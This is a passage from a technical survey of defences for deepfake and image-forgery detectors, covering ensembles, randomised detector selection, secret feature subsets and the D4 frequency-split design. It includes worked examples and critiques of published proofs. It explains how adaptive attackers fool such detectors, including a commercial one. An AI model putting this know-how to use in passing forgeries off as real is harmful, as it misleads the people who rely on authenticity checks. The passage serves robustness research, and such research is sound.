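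The decoy might also work better when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues expect their score-matching attack to be much less effective against an adversarially trained classifier, because its outputs are harder to control with small perturbations. An experiment would then have to show that the combination works better than adversarial training alone.

There seems to be no published adaptive test of the decoy detector. The thesis's table of contents lists white-box and black-box attacks but no adaptive one. No independent re-test is known, though a full search of the papers that cite the design might find one. Nobody has therefore shown that Chen's detector fails against an informed attacker, but the precedents make this likely. A fairly simple experiment could check by perturbing forgeries until the detector's outputs for them match those for real photos, then counting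 how many pass both tests.

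## Combining or randomising several detectors

A decoy stops working once the attacker chooses the right objective. An ensemble, in which several models contribute to one verdict, could in principle be public, because it relies on the difficulty of fooling all its members with one small perturbation. With randomisation, the defender instead makes a secret or random choice about how to judge an image, so the attacker has to prepare a perturbation without knowing exactly which detector it will face.

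### What a second detector adds

The benefit of a second detector depends on the angle between the two gradients. Take two linear detectors like those in the earlier example, each with a gradient of length 5, and a forgery that scores 1.5 on both. Measured by the l2 norm, the attacker needs a perturbation of 1.5/5 = 0.30 to bring one score down to the threshold of zero. Suppose the ensemble accepts an image as real only if both detectors do, and the gradients are at an angle θ. The smallest perturbation that brings both scores to zero then has length

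0.30 / cos(θ/2).

| Angle between gradients | Second score after an attack on the first detector only | Perturbation needed for both | Increase over one detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.02 | 0.301 | 0.4% |
| 60° | 0.75 | 0.346 | 15% |
| 90° | 1.50 | 0.424 | 41% |
| 120° | 2.25 | 0.600 | 100% |

At 10°, the gradients are nearly parallel and the second detector is almost useless. An attacker who doesn't know it exists can fool both detectors by making the perturbation 2% larger. At 90°, an attack on the first detector never changes the second score, however large the perturbation, so the ensemble stops every attacker who ignores the second detector. But an attacker who takes both into account needs only 41% more. The same ensemble can therefore look unbeatable in a transfer test and only slightly stronger than a single detector in an adaptive one. (If we measure the largest change to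 any pixel, as in the earlier example, the increase is 100%.)

Larger angles between gradients help more, but the angle between two accurate detectors' gradients is limited because both scores have to rise from real images to forgeries. Adding detectors also has diminishing returns. With n equally strong detectors whose gradients are at right angles to each other, the perturbation an attacker needs grows by a factor of √n, so doubling it takes four detectors. Carlini and Farid found that forgery detectors fail under perturbations roughly a tenth the size of those that defeat object classifiers. Closing that gap would take about 100 such detectors.

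The perturbation an attacker needs also depends on the voting rule. With three detectors at right angles, it is 0.52 if a single "forged" vote is enough to reject the image. Under majority voting, the attacker only has to fool two detectors, and the perturbation falls back to 0.42. Rejecting on a single vote causes more false alarms, as the earlier calculation for a pair of detectors showed.

### Fragile features that detectors share

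A fragile feature helps a detector classify ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse it. *D4* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work suggesting that the members of an ensemble tend to learn the same fragile features, so an attacker can fool them all by changing those features. This is plausible because the members usually learn the same task from similar data, so the features that most easily separate real from forged images are available to all of them.

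The transfer tests by Eddoubi and colleagues support this for detectors of the same kind, but much less for detectors of different kinds. The table shows the fall in AUC, as a percentage of its original value, at a perturbation limit of 16/255. The 77.6% quoted earlier for detectors built on CLIP is also a fall in AUC, not a share of images. Wang's and Corvi's detectors are convolutional networks, Ojha's and Koutlis's use CLIP, and Cavia's scores small patches of the image separately.

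| Perturbation computed on | Wang | Corvi | Ojha | Koutlis | Cavia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 100 | 93.3 | 7.3 | 35.2 | 56.5 |
| Corvi | 99.3 | 100 | 9.9 | 41.4 | 59.4 |
| Ojha | 5.5 | 4.2 | 100 | 92.4 | 28.6 |
| Koutlis | 3.8 | 4.4 | 77.6 | 93.7 | 31.8 |
| Cavia | 4.2 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 18.5 | 100 |
| Six detectors jointly, without the target | 73.5 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 94.3 | 54.7 |

Wang's and Corvi's detectors behave like the nearly parallel pair. Wang's and Ojha's behave more like the pair at right angles, since perturbations computed on either detector lower the other's AUC by no more than random noise typically does. An ensemble of these detectors should therefore combine different kinds.

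The last row shows how an attacker can respond. Perturbing an image against six detectors jointly also damaged the seventh, whatever its type. Eddoubi and colleagues interpret this as transfer across architectures, but most of the targets were closely related to one of the six. A perturbation computed on Corvi's detector alone damaged Wang's more than the joint attack did (99.3% compared with 73.5%). The joint attack's advantage is that the attacker doesn't need to know the target's type. Cavia's detector, which differs most from the others in how it processes an image, was damaged least.

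Wei and Liu (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception*, recommend choosing ensemble members that make different errors, because these tend to have very different gradients. They also warn that an ensemble made only of models less accurate than the one it protects is a poor defence. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, summarise work by Yang and colleagues showing that low transfer between models requires smoothness as well as different gradients, meaning that the gradients don't change too abruptly. Without smoothness, two gradients at right angles at one image could point in similar directions a short distance away.

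### Three ensembles for forgery detection

Khan, Artusi and Dai (2021), in *Adversarially robust deepfake media detection using fused convolutional neural network predictions*, combined the convolutional networks VGG16, InceptionV3 and XceptionNet. They adapted each network to about 270,000 face images from DFDC, Facebook's deepfake detection dataset. Each network estimates the probability that each frame of a video is fake, and the detector averages these probabilities over frames and networks.

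On 400 DFDC test videos, the ensemble classified 96.5% correctly, about the same as its members (96.25% to 96.75%). It outperformed them on higher-resolution videos from DeepFakeTIMIT, a dataset the networks had not trained on, catching 91.88% compared with 84.06% for the best single network. The networks evidently make different mistakes on unfamiliar forgeries. But all the DeepFakeTIMIT test videos were fake, so this result does not measure false alarms.

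Khan and colleagues also claim that an attack that compromises one model does not affect the ensemble's classification. They perturbed images with FGSM, the one-step attack, using only VGG16's gradient. VGG16's classification was then wrong, but the ensemble's was still correct. They give no success rate for the attack.

Attacking only VGG16 tests the ensemble very little. Even if the attack drives VGG16's probability to zero, the average stays at 0.5 or above and the verdict is still "fake" when the other two networks each give at least 0.75. In that case, the attack can't change the verdict unless the perturbation transfers to the other networks. The relevant attack would raise the loss of the averaged output. This takes hardly more work, because a white-box attacker can compute the gradient through all three networks at once. Khan and colleagues conclude that a detector should also use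 adversarial training.

Dutta, Pandey and Bilgaiyan (2021), in *EnsembleDet*, propose two detectors, one based on an ensemble and the other on a genetic algorithm. They tested both on a version of FaceForensics++ that they had perturbed with FGSM and with the basic iterative method, which repeats the FGSM step. They report better results than the existing detectors XceptionNet and MesoNet. The abstract doesn't name the ensemble's members or its voting rule. Testing on a fixed set of perturbed images suggests that the attack did not target the finished ensemble. If so, the result again concerns transfer.

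According to Hooda and colleagues, both designs rely on different architectures learning different features. The transfer table only partly supports this, since Khan's three members are all convolutional networks. Devasthale and Sural (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Deepfake Video Detection*, also train each member adversarially. This is sensible because it makes each boundary harder to reach, whereas diversity only makes it harder to reach several together. But if each member trains on perturbations made against itself, nothing in the training penalises a weakness that all of them share. Hooda and colleagues later reported attack success rates above 90% for the defences they compared with their own, including EnsembleDet.

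### Ensembles against an attacker who knows about them

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences could add up to a strong one. They worked with ordinary image classification and gave the attacker full knowledge of three combinations:

- Feature squeezing runs a classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. It rejects the image if the outputs differ too much. Reducing colours should remove small changes to many pixels, and smoothing should remove large changes to a few.
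- The specialist ensemble has one classifier for all ten classes and 20 others, each for a subset of classes that attacks tend to confuse or for the remaining classes. Disagreement among them is a sign of an attack.
- The third combination uses three separately published attack detectors and rejects an image if any of them flags it.

He and colleagues found perturbations that defeated all three. The table gives their average l2 norm.

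| Combination | Test images | No defence | Strongest part alone | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | Small colour photos | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Specialist ensemble | Handwritten digits | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three attack detectors | Small colour photos | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

On digits, adding smoothing to colour reduction raised the average perturbation in successful attacks by 23%. On photos, successful attacks on the combination used a smaller average perturbation than those on one of its parts alone, probably because the search against that part had not found the smallest perturbation that would work. These averages are upper limits on what an attacker needs, so the true protection may be lower.

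The specialist ensemble raised the perturbation by 81%, the largest gain in the study from combining classifiers. Some of that gain may come from giving the attack on the ensemble a harder goal. It had to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, while the attack on the undefended classifier could reach any wrong class.

The three attack detectors increased the size of the perturbation by about 60%. Four equally strong linear models at right angles to each other, counting the classifier as the fourth, would have increased it by 100%. He and colleagues found a likely reason for the shortfall when they attacked each detector separately. Perturbations designed for either of two detectors also fooled the third, 96% and 92% of the time, so the third added very little. Perturbations designed for the third fooled the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. Because transfer between two models can be much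 stronger in one direction than the other, testing only one direction could give a defender false confidence.

These experiments used samples of 100 images per dataset and small, old classifiers. The results are still relevant to forgery detection because He and colleagues attacked the combination's actual rule, which Khan and colleagues did not.

The combinations that He and colleagues attacked used different methods, but nobody had trained their members to disagree under attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) describes a way to do so by adding two terms to the training loss. One rewards diversity among the members' predictions for the incorrect classes, and the other rewards a spread-out average prediction. All members should still classify a dog correctly, but one might rate "cat" second and another "horse". A perturbation that makes one member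 classify the dog as a cat should then be less likely to have the same effect on the others.

According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the designers tested this defence with white-box attacks, including PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Tramèr and colleagues, who call it "Ensemble Diversity", still circumvented it, along with twelve other defences. Dbouk and Shanbhag list it with two other ensemble defences that adaptive or stronger attacks defeated. One explicitly pushed the members' gradients apart, and the other gave the members different numerical precision.

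The method would need changes before anyone could use it for forgery detection, because a forgery detector has only two classes. Ensemble members that misclassify an image must therefore all give the same wrong answer. If an attack pushes the members of a ten-class ensemble towards different wrong answers, their votes may be too split for any of those answers to win.

### A secret selection of features

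A defender can also build many possible detectors and keep secret which one is in use. In *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018) propose a detector that uses a random subset of a large set of image statistics. The attacker, who doesn't know the subset, attacks a detector that uses the full set. Chen and colleagues prove under simplifying assumptions that the random selection increases security considerably.

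Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors*, extended the idea to features that a neural network has learned. They used a secret key to select K of the N numbers that a convolutional network for detecting manipulated photos passes to its final layers, then trained new final layers on those K numbers alone. They repeated this with 50 random selections for each K.

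The attacks targeted the original network and fooled it at least 98% of the time. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the new detectors still recognised the manipulation, for one of the two networks tested (N = 1,728). BFGS is an older attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that works.

| Manipulation | Features used | No attack | PGD | FGSM, repeated | BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
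| Resizing | All 1,728 | 98.0 | 31.5 | 0.6 | 20.3 |
| Resizing | 30 | 97.0 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Resizing | 10 | 95.0 | 68.0 | 55.7 | 62.0 |
| Median filter | All 1,728 | 99.0 | 81.9 | 4.3 | 39.7 |
| Median filter | 30 | 96.8 | 79.7 | 30.8 | 56.1 |
| Median filter | 10 | 93.2 | 80.6 | 44.5 | 67.1 |
| Local contrast | All 1,728 | 80.5 | 91.8 | 93.9 | 35.1 |
| Local contrast | 30 | 80.1 | 89.5 | 90.7 | 64.7 |
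| Local contrast | 10 | 78.0 | 88.0 | 89.1 | 78.6 |

(The column without an attack covers real and manipulated images, while the others cover only attacked manipulated ones.)

Ten features out of 1,728 were enough for 93% to 95% accuracy on the first two tasks, so the network's features are highly redundant. Using so few made most of the successful attacks much less effective. In several cases, however, retraining the final layers on part of the original data stopped the attack even when all the features were used. Barni and colleagues say that randomisation is unnecessary in those cases.

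The perturbations were often tiny, with a typical change of about a quarter of a brightness level or less. The attacks had searched for perturbations that only just fooled the original network, and these are the most likely to fail when the decision boundary shifts a little. Larger perturbations might well transfer better.

The attacker in these tests also didn't know that the defence existed. One who did could train several detectors with random selections and perturb the image against all of them, as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet's autoencoders. An attacker who has the original network could more simply make all 1,728 features of a forgery match those of a real photo, so that it makes no difference which ten the key selects. The key is still a better secret than a detector's full set of weights, because the operator can replace it by retraining only the final layers.

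### Picking a detector at random for each image

A randomised ensemble holds several classifiers and picks one at random to classify each image, which takes no more computation than using a single classifier. Pinot and colleagues argued in 2020 that, for any deterministic classifier, a randomised one can be more robust. In their CIFAR-10 tests, picking at random between two classifiers kept about 15 percentage points more accuracy under attack than using one adversarially trained network.

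Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that this gain came from a flaw in the test. The evaluators had followed the usual advice for randomised defences and attacked the average loss over the random choices, which they could calculate exactly because there were only a few classifiers. But an attack on the average may push an input towards a boundary that belongs to none of the classifiers.

The two linear detectors at right angles show how this happens. Suppose the system picks one of them at random for each upload and the perturbation limit is 0.35. An attack on the average loss divides the perturbation equally between them and lowers both scores by 1.24, to 0.26. Both detectors still classify the file as forged, so the tester records a success rate of zero. But if the attacker uses the whole perturbation against the first detector, its score drops by 1.75 to −0.25, and the forgery passes whenever the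 system picks that detector, which is half the time. A forger who can upload the file five times has a 97% chance of getting it through.

In this example, the standard test misses a working perturbation at every limit from 0.30 to 0.42. At an angle of 120°, it misses one at every limit from 0.30 to 0.60. Training methods that push gradients apart can therefore make a randomised ensemble look more robust than it is, as Dbouk and Shanbhag point out. An attack that uses the average loss can also get stuck if the members' gradients cancel out.

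Their attack, ARC, takes the classifiers one at a time. For each, it adds a change that would push the input across that classifier's boundary, then rescales the total perturbation to the permitted size. It keeps the result only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise. They prove that, for linear classifiers that are all initially correct, ARC always finds a perturbation that fools at least one member if such a perturbation exists, and that attacking the average loss doesn't guarantee this. In their main comparison, on CIFAR-10, randomised pairs of networks did worse against ARC than a single adversarially trained network for all five architectures.

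A follow-up, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), introduced an attack stronger than both ARC and the averaging attacks, so even the corrected estimates had been too favourable. Averaging is still reasonable when the random choice is between many small variations of one model, because a single perturbation can often fool most of them. When the choice is between a few quite different models, a tester also has to try attacks that target some of them and ignore the rest.

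Picking one forgery detector at random also provides less protection than the detectors could provide together. In the example, requiring both detectors to accept the image would have stopped every perturbation of 0.35, however often the forger uploaded it. However, this requires more computation and causes more false alarms.

### Random edits before scoring

*Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* (Fatima, Khan and Behzad, December 2025) combines several of these ideas in a detector with two streams. One stream uses a pretrained network to analyse the image's content, and the other analyses the fine residue that remains after filtering. The detector merges their features to produce a score. It scores three copies of the image, each with small random changes to the cropping, brightness curve and JPEG compression, and averages the results.

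During training, the researchers applied three randomly selected types of edit to each image and trained on whichever raised the loss most. The edits came from six types:

- JPEG recompression,
- slight warping,
- removing noise and adding artificial grain,
- smoothing along seams,
- small changes in tone,
- re-encoding of the kind that social media apps do.

They tested the detector on 118 real and 122 forged faces, with and without the same six types of edit. The AUC was 1.0000 in all seven conditions. With one threshold for all conditions, the lowest accuracy was 99.17%, which means two errors among 240 images. (Another passage gives 98.75% for added grain, which doesn't match the paper's own error counts.)

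None of the six edits used as attacks relies on the detector's gradient or scores, so none could adjust to either stream or to the random copies. The detector also trained on these same edits. The result is good evidence that the detector tolerates ordinary processing and simple attempts to hide traces on this dataset, but it provides almost no evidence about adversarial perturbations. Fatima and colleagues describe the random copies as a way to reduce the transfer of attacks, but acknowledge that the detector has no explicit guarantees against adaptive adversaries.

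A suitable test would average the gradient over many random copies, much as Athalye and colleagues did against random resizing. This attack should be appropriate here because the copies are all small variations of one image and the model stays the same. Averaging three copies also makes the verdict steadier from one upload to the next. This helps against a forger who keeps trying the same file, but it makes the score easier for a query-based attacker to estimate.

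### Test images that target several detectors

Attackers can also target several detectors at once, and two recent collections make this easy to test. For RAID, Eddoubi and colleagues perturbed 24,000 images, 4,800 of them real, to raise the average loss of seven detectors. They used three attacks, each at three limits on perturbation size, which produced 216,000 images. Developers can test a new detector on these images without designing an attack.

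They tried the main part of the collection on nine detectors that had played no part in making it. At a limit of 16/255, the damage varied widely:

- The AUC of two published detectors, OmniAID and DDA, fell from 0.78 to 0.15 and from 0.93 to 0.34.
- Three other published detectors, AIDE, Effort and DDD, lost 20% to 25% of their AUC.
- Of four simple classifiers built on pretrained vision models, one lost 28% and the other three lost 13% to 15%.

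The smallest losses are hard to interpret. Random noise reduced the original seven detectors' AUC by 10% to 16% on average, so the last three classifiers may have performed worse because image quality fell, not because the attack transferred. Testing those classifiers with random noise would help distinguish these explanations. The losses of OmniAID and DDA are far too large to be explained by reduced image quality.

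Commercial detectors can be vulnerable too. Eddoubi and colleagues took a generated image that had affected the stock market in 2023 and added a perturbation computed on Corvi's detector. Sightengine's commercial detector rated the original image fake with 70% confidence, but the perturbed version real with 91% confidence.

The second collection comes from AADD-2025, a challenge at the ACM Multimedia conference in which teams attacked deepfake detectors while trying to keep the images close to the originals. It has about 700 high-quality generated images and about 700 low-quality ones. *MIG-COW* (2026), a later attack tested on the same images, lists nine sources for the high-quality set, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and Adobe Firefly. The organisers resized and compressed the low-quality images to imitate what happens to images on social media.

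The results of Korgialas and colleagues described earlier come from this collection. Their attack succeeded more often on the compressed, low-quality images, which already had fewer traces of forgery to hide.

Eddoubi and colleagues warn that a detector that does well on RAID may still fail against an attack designed for that detector. This matters particularly for ensembles, because a single member unlike any of the attacked detectors could be enough for a good result on RAID.

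## Giving each sub-network its own part of the frequency spectrum

All members of an ordinary ensemble see the whole image, so they can come to rely on the same fragile features. To discourage this, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) adds a penalty to the training loss for gradients that point in similar directions, which should leave fewer perturbations that fool every member. But a penalty can't guarantee that the gradients will differ on images outside the training data.

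D4, short for Disjoint Diffusion Deepfake Detection, separates the members by construction. Hooda and colleagues presented it in 2024 at WACV, a computer vision conference, as a detector for images from diffusion models (generators that turn random noise into a picture step by step). It works as follows:

1. The detector uses the DCT to convert the image into frequency components.
2. The detector makes four copies of the components and sets about three quarters of each copy to zero, so that every component survives in exactly one copy.
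3. Each copy goes to its own ResNet-50, which has had adversarial training.
4. The four networks vote on whether the image is forged.

### From pixels to frequencies

The DCT describes an image as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns, from a uniform tone to the finest checkerboard. The weights are the frequency components. An image with only two pixels, a and b, has two components:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

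Here u measures overall brightness and v measures contrast. The conversion loses nothing, because we can work out a and b from u and v. A perturbation has the same l2 norm in pixels as in frequencies, because u² + v² = a² + b². Its l-infinity norm can differ, since raising both pixels by 1 raises u by 1.41 and leaves v unchanged.

D4 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 50,176 frequency components per colour channel. With four members, each receives about 12,500 of them.

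### Why a small part of the spectrum is enough

Splitting the image this way only makes sense if a member can still recognise forgeries from its share. To check this, Hooda and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on random subsets of the frequency components and on random subsets of the pixels. About 6% of the frequencies were enough for good detection, but 6% of the pixels were not. The graph's axis has marks only from 0.5 to 0.8, which suggests that "good" here means an AP of around 80% at best.

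An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection* (Hooda, Fawaz and colleagues, 2022), gives clearer figures for faces from StyleGAN, an older type of generator. An ensemble of eight networks, each with an eighth of the frequencies, had an AUC above 99%, less than one percentage point below that of an undivided detector. Dividing the pixels among the networks instead lowered the AUC to below 92%.

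The usual explanation is that the traces of repeated enlargement described earlier are spread throughout the spectrum. Each frequency component also depends on every pixel, so even a small subset of components draws on the whole image. Pixels are different because many traces of forgery lie in the relationships between neighbouring pixels. If a random 6% of pixels are kept, more than three quarters of them lose all four of their direct neighbours.

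This redundancy is a property of current generators, and Hooda and colleagues accept that D4 may not work on future forgeries that lack these traces. They know of no similarly redundant features for the object-recognition datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but think some audio tasks, such as detecting fake speech, may have them.

### Dealing out the frequencies

If one member is much weaker than the others, an attacker may be able to change the verdict by concentrating on it. The 2022 version divided the frequencies at random, but D4 uses a measure of how useful each frequency is to an attacker. Hooda and colleagues perturb forgeries with 1,000 steps of Carlini and Wagner's attack and calculate the saliency of frequency i as

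sᵢ = average over forgeries x of [∇f(x + δ)ᵢ × δᵢ].

Here δ is the perturbation found for x, and ∇f(x + δ)ᵢ is the detector's gradient with respect to frequency i at the perturbed image. Multiplying this gradient by the attack's change to frequency i approximates the share of the attack's effect that comes from that frequency. The saliency is therefore high if the attack changes the frequency a lot and the detector is sensitive to that frequency.

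They then rank the frequencies by saliency and deal them out to the members in turn. With four members, the first gets ranks 1, 5, 9 and so on, and the fourth gets ranks 4, 8, 12 and so on. This slightly favours the first member, which gets the highest-ranked frequency in every round. If eight frequencies had saliencies from 8 down to 1, the members' totals would be 12, 10, 8 and 6. As long as no saliency is negative, the gap between the largest and smallest totals can't exceed the largest single saliency, so the imbalance hardly matters with thousands of frequencies.

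In practice, each member received a nearly even mix of low and high frequencies. Saliencies were lower and closer together in the four-member detector than in an undivided one. Hooda and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, though they call saliency a heuristic measure.

### Training and voting

Each member trains on the same 39,000 real and 39,000 forged images. Training uses a 50-step PGD attack and the TRADES loss, which penalises both errors on unperturbed images and changes in the output when the attack perturbs them. The members don't depend on one another, so they can train in parallel. One pass through the data takes about 18 minutes per member on four graphics cards, so the maximum of 20 passes takes six hours. Checking an image takes 0.7 seconds, compared with 0.6 for a single network.

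Hooda and colleagues analyse two voting rules for n members. Under at-least-one voting, an image counts as forged if any member classifies it as forged. Under majority voting, at least n/2 members (rounded up) must do so. They don't state which rule their main experiments used.

### Why the gradients are at right angles

In the two-pixel image, suppose member A receives only u and member B receives only v. Raising either pixel raises u by the same amount, so A's gradient with respect to the pixels is a multiple of (1, 1). Raising pixel a increases v and raising pixel b decreases it by the same amount, so B's gradient is a multiple of (1, −1). The dot product of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so the gradients are at right angles. This is true whatever the two networks have learned, because their weights affect only the multiples.

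The argument for a full-size image has the same form:

- Treat each DCT pattern as a list of pixel values. Any two different patterns have a dot product of zero.
- A member's output depends on the pixels only through its own frequency components. By the chain rule, its gradient is therefore a weighted sum of its own patterns.
- The dot product of two members' gradients is then a weighted sum of dot products between patterns, each pairing one member's pattern with the other's.
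- The members have no pattern in common, so every term is zero.

The proof requires the members to share no components and the patterns themselves to be at right angles, as they are in the DCT but might not be in another transform. Rescaling each component separately before it reaches the network only changes the weights in the sum, so the proof still holds.

### Counting the directions that remain

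Hooda and colleagues use the right angles to show that fewer independent perturbations can fool the ensemble than can fool one member. They build on a result that Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues proved in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017).

Let g be the gradient of a model's loss at some forgery, γ the increase in loss that changes the verdict, and ε the limit on the perturbation's l2 norm. The size of the adversarial subspace is the largest number k of perturbations that are all at right angles to each other, stay within the limit and raise the loss by at least γ. If we treat the loss as linear, then

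k = ε²‖g‖² / γ², rounded down,

and k can't exceed the number of pixel values.

The proof uses Pythagoras' theorem. A perturbation within the limit can raise the loss by γ only if the gradient has a component of at least γ/ε in that direction. The squares of the gradient's components along k perpendicular directions add up to at most ‖g‖², so k(γ/ε)² can't exceed ‖g‖², which gives the formula. An attacker can reach this maximum by choosing k perpendicular directions that all make the same angle with the gradient.

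Suppose the gradient has norm 2, the loss has to rise by 1, and the perturbation limit is 3. The smallest successful perturbation runs straight along the gradient and has length 1/2 = 0.5, a sixth of the limit. One member then allows 9 × 4 / 1 = 36 directions, or 6², the square of the ratio of the limit to that length. Each direction is about 80° from the gradient, so moving along it raises the loss only a sixth as fast as moving along the gradient, but a perturbation of length 3 still raises it by 1.

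Suppose an attacker has to fool four such members. A perturbation r must satisfy r · gⱼ ≥ 1 for each member j, so its dot product with the sum of the gradients must be at least 4. The gradients are at right angles, so their sum has norm √(4 × 2²) = 4, and the formula gives 9 × 16 / 16 = 9 directions. If the four gradients were identical, their sum would have norm 8 and the formula would still give 36.

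The smallest perturbation that fools all four members moves 0.5 along each gradient, so its length is √(4 × 0.25) = 1.0. This is 0.5 multiplied by the factor of √n from the earlier discussion of ensembles. The limit of 3 is three times this length, which gives 3² = 9 directions. The smaller number of directions and the greater distance are therefore the same benefit, expressed in two ways.

For members that may differ, Hooda and colleagues give the number of directions under at-least-one voting as

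k = ε² × (‖g₁‖² + … + ‖gₙ‖²) / (γ₁ + … + γₙ)², rounded down.

The paper presents this formula as exact, but in general it gives only an upper bound. Take two members with gradients of norm 2, one needing a loss increase of 1 and the other an increase of 6. At a perturbation limit of 3, the formula gives one direction that fools both, but fooling both takes a perturbation of length √(0.5² + 3²) ≈ 3.04, so there are none. Treating the bound as exact therefore understates the protection. The 2022 version correctly stated the result as an upper bound.

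### A claim that doesn't hold for l-infinity limits

Hooda and colleagues also claim that, under an l-infinity limit, n near-identical members reduce the number of directions by a factor of n². This extends a method from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) for finding many perturbations at right angles to each other under such a limit.

To find four, the method randomly sorts the values into groups of four. Each perturbation changes every value by the full limit. Within each group, it follows the sign of the gradient at three values and goes against it at the fourth, which is different for each perturbation. Any two perturbations then agree at two values in each group and disagree at the other two, so they are at right angles. Each has a net effect of two values out of four, half that of the best possible perturbation. In general, k such perturbations each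 have 1/√k of the full effect, so the number of directions for one model is

k = (ε‖g‖₁ / γ)²,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the gradient.

For n members, Hooda and colleagues divide the expression in brackets by n and take the smallest result among the members. Their proof assumes that no two members' gradients are non-zero at the same position. This is true when the positions are frequency components, but not when they are pixels. For example, the two frequency components of a two-pixel image, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are both non-zero at both pixels.

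The conclusion is wrong even where the assumption is true. An l-infinity limit applies to each position separately, so the attacker can use the full limit against every member at once. For example, if two members have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), the required loss increase is 1 and the limit is 1, then the perturbation (1, 1) fools both. The formula gives (1/2)² = 1/4, which rounds down to zero members. The mistake appears to be in the last step of the proof, which averages over all positions although each gradient is nonzero at only a fraction of them.

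Disjoint frequencies can still help under a limit on pixel changes. In the earlier example of two linear detectors with unrelated signs, the attacker needed twice the limit to fool both. With four such detectors, all the signs agree at an eighth of the pixels, three agree at half of them, and the signs split evenly at the rest, where a change has no overall effect. The attacker then needs about 2.7 times the limit, less than the factor of four that the claim implies. The gain depends on how the members' gradients overlap in pixel space, which the lemma omits.

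### One member is the wrong comparison

The l2 result compares the whole ensemble with one of its members, which uses only a quarter of the spectrum. An operator choosing a detector would want to compare the ensemble with a single detector that uses the full spectrum.

If an undivided linear detector's loss is the sum of the four members' losses, its gradient is the sum of their gradients, with norm 4, and its loss has to rise by 4. This gives 9 × 16 / 16 = 9 directions and a smallest successful perturbation of 4/4 = 1.0, the same as for the ensemble. The vote adds no robustness here because the smallest perturbation that raises the total loss by 4 also raises each member's loss by 1. The vote does help when the members need different increases. With two members that need increases of 1 and 3, the attacker needs a perturbation of 1.58 to fool both but only 1.41 to fool a detector that uses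 their summed loss, a difference of 12%.

The theorem therefore can't explain why D4 withstood attacks better than an undivided network in the team's experiments. Hooda and colleagues suggest that a detector given all the frequencies may overfit to a few fragile ones, while splitting the frequencies forces each member to learn sturdier traces. This fits the linear example. If an undivided detector in effect uses only a quarter of the frequencies, it is as weak as a single member, with 36 directions and a smallest perturbation of 0.5. Splitting would then make use of the evidence in the other frequencies.

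Other possible explanations include the larger total number of weights and the voting rule. Adding the four members' scores instead of letting them vote would show how much voting contributes. Training an undivided network with random frequencies removed from each image would test the overfitting explanation.

The 2022 version compares split detectors with an undivided one. For each of 1,000 correctly classified images, it uses the l-infinity method to build a set of perturbations at right angles to one another and counts how many fool the detector. The average was 5 for the undivided detector, and 2, 0.5 and 0.006 for detectors split two, four and eight ways, though another passage in the paper gives about 26 for the undivided detector. The average falls much faster than in proportion to the number of sub-networks. But the perturbations were single steps along the members' average gradient,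 and such attacks often miss perturbations that exist.

### Fewer directions and a linear approximation

Treating the loss as linear can be badly wrong even for a linear detector, because cross-entropy is curved. In the earlier example of a forgery rated 99% likely to be forged, the loss must rise from about 0.01 to 0.69 to reach the 50% threshold. The loss initially rises by only 0.01 for each unit the score falls, so the linear approximation predicts that the score must fall by 68 units, when it only needs to fall by 4.6. Using the score instead of the loss avoids this problem, and the worked examples here are best read that way.

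Networks also add curvature, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* reports that training on single-step attacks made the linear approximation worse for every digit classifier tested. D4's members train on 50-step attacks, which should reduce this problem, but Hooda and colleagues don't report how close to linear the members are.

Even a small adversarial subspace can be large enough for an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues tested two pairs of digit classifiers, finding adversarial directions on one network in each pair and counting how many also fooled the other. The average was 24.9 for the fully connected pair and 2.2 for the convolutional pair. But random combinations of the directions found on the first network fooled the second 89% of the time in the fully connected pair and still 63% in the convolutional one. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) also concludes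 that even small subspaces can overlap between models.

Hooda and colleagues argue that fewer directions make perturbations harder for black-box attackers to find. This would hold if attackers searched blindly, but blind search is hopeless even against one member. A colour image of this size has 150,528 values, so 36 directions and 9 are both a negligible share. In the worked example, a random perturbation of length 3 typically changes the loss by about 0.015, but a successful attack has to raise it by 1. Query attacks that use only the detector's verdict look for the accepted image closest to the forgery, so the doubled distance probably hinders them more than the smaller number of directions does.

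The sub-networks' gradients are also at right angles whatever the task, but this didn't prevent the defence from failing against larger perturbations on CIFAR-10. A four-member version classified 59.8% of images correctly under attack at a perturbation limit of 1/255, compared with 1.7% for an undivided model. At 4/255, the figures were 1.2% and 0.1%.

### Majority voting with four members

Hooda and colleagues define majority voting so that two "forged" votes out of four are enough to reject an image. An attacker therefore has to fool at least three of the four members. But in their lemma for majority voting, they count the perturbations that fool at least two. The lemma's threshold is correct when the ensemble has an odd number of members, but one too low when the number is even.

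| Members the attacker must fool | Smallest successful perturbation | Directions that fool the same members |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 36 |
| Two (majority, as counted in the lemma) | 0.71 | 18 |
| Three (majority, as defined) | 0.87 | 12 |
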